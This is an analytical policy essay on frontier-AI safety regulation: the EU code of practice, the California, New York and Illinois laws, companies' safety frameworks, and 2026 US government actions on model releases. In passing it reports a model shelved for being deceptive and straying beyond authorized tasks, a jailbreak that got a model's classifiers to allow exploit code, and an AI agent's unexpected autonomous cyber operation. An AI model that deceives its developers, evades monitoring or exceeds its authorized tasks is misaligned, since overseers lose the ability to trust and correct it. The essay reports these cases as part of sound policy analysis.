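Signing the code also commits a company to follow its own framework. The company can change the framework, but it must record how and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days. It could use such a change to loosen a limit if the framework as a whole stayed at the state of the art.

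### Scheduled updates and lighter treatment

A company must review its framework at least once a year. It must also send the AI Office a new report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless their abilities are unchanged or it is about to release a more capable one. An update is due sooner if something seriously weakens the argument that a model is safe. The Future of Life Institute's edition gives examples such as new tools, more computing power for each answer, a serious incident, and better methods of testing. If the company's own change to a model would seriously weaken that argument, it must finish a full reassessment before releasing the change.

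This approach is broader than the FDA's plans for medical devices, which cover only the changes they list. An AI developer can make an unforeseen change without asking permission, but the regulator hasn't agreed to the tests in advance.

A company can skip outside testing for a particular danger if it classifies a model as "similarly safe or safer" by comparison with a reference model that it knows well. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on general ability or on the dangerous ability, apart from differences too small to matter. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and must add another safety margin to allow for errors in the comparison. If the model qualifies for every danger that the company has identified, the company can also skip the six-monthly reports.

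Small increases in risk could add up if each new model became the reference for the next, as they could for the tumor tool. The code seems to prevent this, because a new reference model must have completed the full assessment, and a model that skipped part of it probably doesn't qualify. But a model on the market before the code was published can serve as a reference without that assessment, as long as there is no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. This resembles the older rules that Boeing used for the 737 MAX, except that the lighter treatment covers only models no more capable than the reference model.

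The code's security commitment can loosen by itself, because it doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download. As freely available models improve, the commitment will cover fewer of companies' older models. The exemption is reasonable where theft is the concern, since a thief gains little by stealing a model weaker than one they can download for free.

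### A new tool that raises the score

A template from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes a sample tier for a model that can carry out cyberattacks on its own. Suppose a developer adopts a tier like this and measures it with 100 simulated attacks on company networks. It decides that the risk would be unacceptable if the model could complete 60 of them. It allows 10 points in case its tests miss some of the model's ability, and 5 in case the model improves later, so it will stop at

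60 − 10 − 5 = 45

The model completes 40, and the developer releases it.

Three months later the developer builds a tool that lets the model scan a network and keep notes on what it finds. With the tool, the model completes 52 of the attacks. OpenAI's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that software around a model can easily have an effect this large. The new score is below 60 but above 45, so the developer's own criteria don't allow it to release the tool as it is. It could offer the tool only to vetted security firms, add safeguards and reassess the risk, or abandon the tool.

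It might also reconsider the margin. The developer could argue that testing with the tool has removed much of the uncertainty, so it now needs to allow only 3 points for weak testing:

60 − 3 − 5 = 52

The model would then just pass. A skeptic would answer that one tool added 12 points, more than the 10 the developer had allowed, so the old allowance was too small. If the developer raised it to 12, the stopping point would fall to 43 and the model would be 9 points over. Both sides are using the same test result, and the word "appropriate" doesn't settle the argument. The skeptic has the stronger case, because the developer has just found a large gap in its testing and has no evidence that it was the last one. But the developer decides first, and the AI Office would have to notice the smaller margin and challenge it.

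The margin matters most when somebody else builds the tool. If an outside programmer had published it, the model would have become more dangerous without any action by the developer, which would then have had "a reasonable amount of time" to update its report. In the meantime, the 15-point margin would have kept the model below 60. A developer that allowed only 5 points could have released a model that scored 50, and the same 12-point increase would have taken it to 62.

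### How one company's practice can become everyone's duty

The code requires "at least state-of-the-art" methods for evaluating models, modeling risks, estimating them and checking whether safeguards work. Its glossary defines *best practice* as the methods that developers accept as the best at a given time. The *state of the art* is the forefront of research, governance and technology, and "goes beyond best practice". A method therefore doesn't need wide acceptance to count as state of the art. A single company could set the standard, and in principle a university laboratory that has never released a model could too.

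Suppose a developer invents a test that catches models hiding their abilities, and voluntarily spends €2 million per model on it. If the test clearly works better than older ones, the AI Office could reasonably conclude that a rival's older test no longer meets the code. The rival would have to match the new test, and the inventor could no longer drop it. Nobody would have amended the code, set a starting date or compared the cost with the benefit. The US backfit rule usually requires the NRC to justify a new staff interpretation before imposing it on an existing plant, whereas the code has only a general principle that measures should be proportionate to the risk.

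METR (2025) later published a template framework, drawn mainly from the code's safety chapter, but warns that "we do not believe it is state-of-the-art". A company that copied the template word for word could therefore address the chapter's headings and still fall short of its state-of-the-art standard.

The inventor of the test has an incentive to hide it, just as the productive firm in the ratchet models hides what it can do. If the inventor uses the test, it can't easily hide it from the AI Office, because its report has to describe its evaluations. It could still keep the test from its rivals, since EU law protects confidential business information. The AI Office would then find it hard to blame a rival for not using a method the rival couldn't have known about, but the rival's models would go without the better test. Alternatively, the inventor might publish the test so that rivals have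 to pay for something similar, much as Whirlpool lobbied for stricter efficiency rules.

Several features of the code weaken the objection. A company doesn't have to copy the leader's method. It may use a less advanced one that can conclusively rule out the risk, and the drafters wanted regulators to recognize cheaper methods that work equally well. The code also applies the phrase "state of the art" mainly to measurement. Safeguards themselves only have to be "appropriate", although the introduction to the chapter adds that this will often mean at least the state of the art. The distinction is sensible because a test that reveals an ability another test misses is fairly clearly better, whereas researchers may disagree for years about which of two safeguards prevents more harm.

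On paper, a moving standard is also close to the ideal rule for a safeguard that may prove useless. It would make rivals use the new test when they might otherwise skip it. If researchers then showed that models could easily fool the test, it would no longer be at the forefront, and the duty to use it would lapse without a repeal.

In practice, a cautious company may keep the useless measure anyway, because it can't be sure that the AI Office agrees with the new evidence. In the earlier two-period model, a safeguard cost 10 per period, brought the firm 14, and proved useless with probability p. If q is the chance that the firm feels obliged to keep a useless safeguard, its expected gain is

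8 − 4p − 10pq

A firm that thinks the chances are even (p = 0.5) expects to gain 3.5, halfway between the 6 that a free firm gains and the 1 that a firm bound by a permanent rule gains. Nearly half the benefit of a flexible rule then disappears because the firm doesn't know how the regulator will interpret it. The AI Office could restore much of that benefit by announcing when it considers a method out of date. The drafters asked it to publish roughly this kind of guidance, on how to comply as the technology develops.

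### Signatories, enforcement and the 2026 amendments

The code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Most companies with the most advanced models have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but for the first year the AI Office could only engage with companies informally. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, gain access to models for testing, require safeguards, and have a model withdrawn from the market. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027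 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The Commission planned to use these formal powers sparingly, as a fallback to technical discussions with companies, which it calls "a first tool of choice". It expected to continue or intensify the discussions after August. In the first year, the AI Office had used them to improve how companies assess and reduce risks.

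The AI Office can quickly question a margin or an outdated test in private discussions, but other companies may not learn what it asked for, and the public can't check whether it treats companies alike. Because standards like "appropriate" and "state of the art" are so open, private requests could come to matter more than the published text, as the Chinese regulator's unwritten demands seem to have done. Formal decisions would give companies clearer precedents.

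*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that, days before the new powers began, an AI agent acting on its own carried out an unexpected cyber operation, the first such case to be reported. Under the code, a company has five days to report its model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach, and two days if the model seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. Such reports could give the AI Office direct evidence that a company's margin was too small.

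The AI Office can use that evidence only if it has staff who can dispute a developer's test results. The drafters recommended expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act that July, promises the AI Office "adequate resources" without giving a number. It also gives the office sole authority over most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, so the same regulator can examine a model and the tools its developer adds.

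The amendments made the code slightly less likely to become law. Previously, the Commission could have approved the code in a legal act that gave it "general validity" throughout the EU. Parliament and the Council removed that power because codes have only "limited legal effect". The Commission must still assess whether the code covers the Act's duties and publish its conclusion. If the AI Office finds the code inadequate, the Commission can write binding common rules.

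The same law postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the technical standards for them were late, but it didn't postpone the duties for general-purpose models. If the standards for those models are late too, companies can keep using the code until the standards are ready.

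## State laws that enforce AI developers' own safety rules

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Each developer decides how much to promise in its framework, so the minimum requirement is mostly whatever the company has written down. The EU code at least requires a developer's safety margin to be appropriate, but these state laws set no such test.

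### What the three laws require

California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A company that trains one needs a framework if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including the capability levels at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards the company applies, its use of outside assessors, and the dangers of models that it uses only internally. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or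 escaping control.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for California legislators, says the bill only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with these risks. The law doesn't set capability thresholds or specify which safeguards are good enough.

New York and Illinois copied most of California's law. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it. The final version, signed in March 2026, closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315, which goes further by requiring annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). The table draws on the final texts, including the New York State Senate's *Responsible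 AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Who needs a framework | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| Material change to a framework | Publish it with reasons within 30 days | Same | Same |
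| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |
| Who recommends updates to the law | Department of Technology, on definitions, yearly | Office in the Department of Financial Services, yearly from 2028 | Emergency Management Agency, yearly from 2029 |

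In all three states, a company must alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Smaller companies that train such large models don't need a framework, but they must publish basic facts about each model and report incidents.

The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without an injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. State agencies may therefore hear little about near misses, which would be some of the best evidence that a developer's safety margin is shrinking. They do receive confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

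New York and Illinois also bar large developers from building or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement must list the company's owners, addresses and contacts. Unlike an applicant for a safety license, the company doesn't have to provide evidence that its models are safe. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees.

### A minimum that the company can rewrite

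The company writes its own minimum, so it can also lower it. Suppose its framework promises a particular test for weapons knowledge before every release. If researchers show that models can easily fool the test, the company can drop it and publish its reasons. A permanent rule would require the company to keep running a useless test.

The company can use the same procedure to drop a good test because a rival is about to release first. It must publish a justification, but the law doesn't require the justification to be convincing. The wording also seems to let a company change its framework, release a model under the new version, and publish the change up to 30 days later. The EU code allows only five business days. The report due at the model's release would give outsiders some clues about the change, since it must summarize the company's risk assessments.

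### Why a company might promise less

A company takes on a legal risk when it makes an enforceable promise, as nuclear operators do when they make written commitments to the NRC. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to promise outside testing before every release. The promise would win it business worth $100,000. The developer sees a 20% chance that, under deadline pressure, it will release a model untested without first amending its framework. If it does, there is a 30% chance that the attorney general will find out and win the maximum penalty for a first violation. The expected penalty is

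0.2 × 0.3 × $1,000,000 = $60,000

so the promise is worth making. If an annual audit raised the chance of discovery to 90%, the expected penalty would be

0.2 × 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $180,000

and the developer would do better to leave the promise out. It might still make the promise if customers trusted audited promises much more, so that this one became worth over $180,000. A more careful developer with a 5% chance of slipping would expect to pay only $45,000 and would keep the promise either way. Audits would therefore mostly drive out promises that developers were likely to break. The public would still lose something, because the first developer would have kept its word 80% of the time.

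A $1 million fine is only 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that needs a framework, so bad publicity probably matters more. The risk of bad publicity is also the main reason to expect companies to keep making promises. Anyone can compare two published versions of a framework, and a developer that quietly promised less than its rivals could lose customers and staff.

Anthropic has long relied on this argument, which it calls a "race to the top". It published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework, in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. This is good evidence that companies compete for trust, but weaker evidence about what they will promise now, because at the time no state could fine them for breaking a promise.

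Anthropic now keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document and covers its state-law duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) justifies the separation on the grounds that the policy uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers on the scale of threats to human existence, whereas SB 53 starts at 50 casualties. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, calls the compliance framework weaker and says it contains no binding provisions on internal use, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The definitions do differ, but that would not explain why the legal document should promise less.

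Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Calvin's wider criticism by listing sacrifices the company had made for safety, including supporting SB 53 and delaying its Mythos model. These suggest that Anthropic is willing to give things up for safety, but Calvin's point is about which promises a court could enforce, and in that respect the two-document arrangement fits the incentive problem well. The law still offers some protection because it bans materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic could be liable if it falsely claimed to follow its voluntary policy, unless the claim was reasonable and made in good faith.

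A company can also reduce its legal risk by writing vaguely. In February 2026 Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaching SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework then required safeguards against the model acting on goals of its own, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, which its tests suggested the model couldn't do. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it was confident it had complied with the law.

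The dispute was about what OpenAI meant by a sentence it had written. New York's law might help a little here, because it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, a phrase that isn't in California's law.

### What the Illinois auditor checks

Without audits, a state would rely mainly on journalists, whistleblowers or its own suspicions to discover that a developer had broken its own safety rules. California and Illinois protect employees who report violations. New York's final law left out the whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

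The Illinois auditor must assess the developer's internal controls and report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's main duties, which include following its own framework. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

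An audit against a developer's own safety framework should catch a developer that skips a test it promised to run. It does much less about a developer that never promised the test, because the auditor doesn't have to judge whether the framework is good enough. If a framework made few promises, the auditor would have little to check and the developer would pass easily.

The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. Perhaps they expected the audits to cost them little, or wanted rivals to face the same scrutiny.

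### How the companies' frameworks have changed

Anthropic's changes are the best documented. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless measures were in place to keep the risk acceptable. The company's policy updates page (2026) records several smaller changes up to that point. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six. It had finished one round three days late and argued that rushing made the tests worse. It also admitted that some tests had not been designed to establish the safety buffer it had promised, because it could not confidently predict how fast a model's abilities would grow.

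In March 2025 Anthropic tightened its safety policy by adding a capability level for models that could substantially help state weapons programs. Two months later it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its next level of security had to stop. It activated that level the same month, so it may have been fitting the standard to what it could meet.

The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place. It also turned some of the strictest measures, including a level of security meant to stop very capable attackers, into recommendations for the whole industry. Its main reasons were that tests had proved too ambiguous to show clearly when a model had crossed a danger level, governments had acted slowly, and one company could not meet the highest standards alone. It also argued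 that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

In return, Anthropic promised to publish a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, the power to approve the reviewers. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals that it doesn't treat as binding. It met one goal, building an automated system to find ways around its safeguards, nearly three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

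*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, stresses that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders nevertheless saw a broken commitment. Both are right, because Anthropic kept the protections it had but gave up promises about more capable models before those promises could force it to pause. A regulator that had counted on that pause as part of the safety margin would have lost it just as it was becoming relevant.

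SB 53 probably wasn't the main cause of the rewrite, though it had taken effect less than two months earlier. Anthropic's stated reasons concern rivals, testing and politics, and it covered its legal duties in a separate document.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already made some of their commitments depend on what competitors did. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) said that the company might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. The same version stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and left it to other company policies. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 2, February 2025) said that the company's adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Version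 3 (September 2025) tightened the framework by adding harmful manipulation to the dangers it covers and extending safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses.

All three companies were therefore worried about rivals that skip safeguards. The state laws do little about this because they hold each company to its own promises and set no common level of safety. Anthropic's policy now partly addresses the problem with commitments that apply only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

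### The model that OpenAI didn't release

A voluntary standard can still stop a release. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

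OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and decided whether to release the model. No state law specifies how much deception is acceptable, so a company with a looser standard could have legally released the same model. SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to publish the failed tests, because it requires a public report only when a company deploys a model.

The case is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a release date to protect a margin that the law doesn't require. It is weaker evidence that a developer would do so when safety and sales conflict more sharply, as they would over a model that worked well for customers but could help somebody build a weapon. Customers don't want a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold this one back.

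Anthropic made a similar choice two months later. It raised the safety and security standards it must meet before training its next generation of models, and moved the start of training from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. Under the promise to pause that Anthropic had dropped, outsiders would have known in advance when to expect a pause, whereas this delay depended on the judgment of the company's leaders at the time.

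### Evaluators inside the companies

Both companies have also let outsiders check more than California or New York requires. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) compares them to the examiners bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto the METR staff's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

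These evaluators can examine whether a company's reasoning about risk is sound, which the Illinois auditor may ignore. According to Mowshowitz, METR has already questioned the methodology of an Anthropic risk report while agreeing that the risk was low.

Embedded evaluators are less independent than bank examiners. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI set up these arrangements voluntarily and no state law requires them to continue. Amodei has proposed requiring embedded evaluators by law, which would keep them in place after a critical report and extend them to companies that would never have invited them.

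### Whether transparency is a good place to start

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that California's law has no systematic way to verify compliance and sets no standard that a company's promises must meet. A developer could write that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. Even if the developer found a serious danger in a model already in use, the law itself would not require it to reduce that danger. ARI also objects that the law does not give any agency the power to respond to an emergency.

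ARI is right about the text of the law. The best defense of SB 53 is that legislators did not yet know which standard to set. After vetoing a stricter bill in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. The report argues for transparency on the grounds that the public and government know too little about what developers do, and SB 53 repeats much of this argument in its findings. Published frameworks and incident reports would supply evidence for later rules and let customers reward good practice in the meantime. Writing today's tests into law might lock in methods that soon prove mistaken. Anthropic's trouble interpreting its own biology tests suggests that this danger is real.

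But the report called for independent verification as well as disclosure, warning that companies can distort public understanding, as tobacco companies did. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030. Legislators removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York made similar concessions. According to ARI, the bill its legislature first passed required reasonable safeguards and barred the release of models that posed unreasonable risks. The final law contains neither provision. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the maximum penalties were also cut to a tenth of the original $10 million and $30 million.

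ARI's remaining complaint is that SB 53 is hard to update. The earlier version would have let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered. Now the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions, which take effect only if the legislature adopts them, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less than 10²⁶ operations, those models will stay outside the law until legislators act. ARI accepts that California, which passes hundreds of bills a year, could probably make such updates. It doubts that Congress could if it copied the law, and SB 53 already does not apply where federal law preempts it. New York's office has somewhat more freedom because it can add reporting requirements by regulation, but it has no explicit power to set a level of safety.

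## US decisions on AI model releases without published criteria

The three state laws penalize developers for breaking their own safety rules. Federal officials intervened more directly in 2026. In June, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models, which took the models offline for everyone, and White House offices asked OpenAI to hold back another model. Officials did not publish criteria for either decision. In August, they finished a framework for later releases, which they also kept private.

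### The June 2 order

The policy began in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Some officials publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press. President Trump called off the signing of a first draft of the order, saying he didn't want the government to slow innovation. He signed a revised version on June 2.

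The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities and design a voluntary framework for government access. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". The framework would let developers give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. Under Section 3(c), nothing in this program authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

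The classified threshold determines which models the government wants to see. The order doesn't set a safety level those models must reach, so a developer who knew the threshold still wouldn't know the minimum requirement.

### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos went to a few cybersecurity partners. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

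Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. Such letters take effect immediately, without public notice or comment (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Commerce had used them to block sales of advanced chips to China, but the government had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

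The order's legal basis was uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one rule cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, but the order covered all foreign nationals. People who use Fable also never receive its code or weights, so Anthropic may not be exporting anything to them.

Anthropic and the government disagree about how serious the problem was. Amazon researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way around Fable's safeguards, that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and in one case to write code exploiting one. According to Rozenshtein, former White House AI czar David Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow and complained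 that the government had provided only verbal evidence. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every other model the company tested could write the same exploit code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Commerce did not publish an assessment with its order, so outsiders could not compare the two accounts.

Anthropic's explanation of its safeguards shows why the lack of a minimum requirement mattered. Smaller AI systems called classifiers screen requests to Fable and block dangerous ones. Anthropic deliberately sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless too. It calls this extra blocking a "safety margin" and had made it larger for Fable than for any earlier model. In Anthropic's view, the jailbreak had bypassed only this extra blocking and had not given access to Fable's dangerous abilities.

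If that is right, the government acted while the model was still some distance from causing serious harm. Anthropic had to guess what the government required, like the architect who has to guess what an inspector means by "promptly". If Sacks is right that the jailbreak produced something like a working cyber weapon, the safety margin was already gone. A published minimum would have shown which technical facts mattered, though it would not have settled them.

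Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The company says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Commerce allowed some US organizations to use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30.

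Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). According to DW, a letter from Lutnick listed conditions that Anthropic had accepted, such as proactively detecting and addressing security risks. Neither the post nor the letter sets a level that another developer could aim for. In effect, officials raised the minimum for one company, while rivals whose models could write the same code faced no such order.

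### OpenAI's limited preview

On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before launch. The next day, OpenAI offered the model to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

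OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) calls the preview a short-term step taken at the government's request and argues that it should not become the long-term default. OpenAI had judged that Sol, the strongest version, did not reach the "Critical" cybersecurity level in its own safety framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. Officials may have used a stricter threshold or doubted that these tests captured everything Sol could do.

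OpenAI got approval for a broad launch on July 8, twelve days after the preview began.

### The framework that companies can read and the public can't

The White House finished the framework by its August deadline. The order classified the cyber test but not the framework. But an official told reporters that the White House would not necessarily broadcast unclassified material to everyone, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4, officials went over the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies.

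The public knows the framework's contents only through people briefed on those meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Officials from several agencies would carry out the review. They told companies to submit models as close to release as possible, which leaves less time to change a model if the review finds a problem. During the review, models would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs and limits on employees' access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took this to mean that a developer's own staff might lose some access to its model.

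The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. Their developers avoid a review, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported worries that companies outside the briefings would not volunteer for a process they knew little about. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, described a similar complaint from more than 25 organizations on the left and right, which asked the White House to publish the framework in September. Their argument is persuasive for small developers of closed models, because a large rival can prepare for a review that the small developers haven't seen.

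On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies had to publish a review's results or disclose who had taken part. OpenAI had chosen to disclose that it submitted its Astra model, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "productive".

The White House then added voluntary commitments in a one-page accord, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on September 29 (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board oversight committee. Trump called the commitments "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The accord gives more detail on who will check a model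 than on what would make it too dangerous to release. The new task force has 120 days from early October to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

### Voluntary review or licensing?

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration now acts as a licensing agency would, deciding what standard a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public may have it. The think tank calls participation voluntary in name only, because OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing the action against Anthropic. It accepts that this action may have been legitimate, but objects that Congress never explicitly authorized the system.

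At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the administration's export control chief, said companies now knew that Commerce had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the June order, according to S&P Global (2026).

The administration says that the review program is voluntary and that the export controls were a separate response to a particular danger. OpenAI also described its preview as cooperation with a request, and Kessler told the committee that Commerce had acted on its own evaluation of the risk. The distinction is sound on the narrow legal point, because Section 3(c) limits only what that part of the order authorizes, and Commerce relied on export law.

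Fable needed an actual license for foreign users during the 18 days of export controls, while GPT-5.6 did not, although OpenAI couldn't be sure that Commerce would take no action if it refused the government's request. "De facto licensing" is accurate if refusing a request usually leads to an order. So far there is only one example, and Anthropic and the government disagree about its facts. If a developer skipped the review and released a powerful model without government intervention, that would support the administration's position, but participation is confidential, so the public might never learn of the case.

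### Building to an unknown minimum

The program sets no written safety standard, so officials have wide discretion to demand more from one model than from another, and a developer can't tell how much margin its safeguards provide. Advance testing didn't solve this problem for Anthropic, since the order came three days after Fable's release even though government staff had helped test the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

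Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that officials will shut its new model down for 18 days, at a cost of $10 million a day. An additional filter would cost $20 million, mostly in lost customers, but the developer expects it to cut the chance of a shutdown to 5%. The expected saving is

(0.20 − 0.05) × 18 × $10 million = $27 million

so the developer adds the filter. The model may already have been safe enough for the officials, in which case the $20 million bought nothing. The developer won't find out, because it will see the same result whether the filter prevented a shutdown or nobody was considering one. It will probably keep the filter, much as banks stayed out of buffers they were free to use.

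If the developer instead believes officials mostly punish companies they dislike, it might expect the filter to cut the chance only to 15%. The expected saving falls to $9 million, so the developer leaves the filter out and may spend the money on lobbyists instead. Unpublished criteria can therefore make developers too cautious or not cautious enough, depending on whether they think officials are judging safety.

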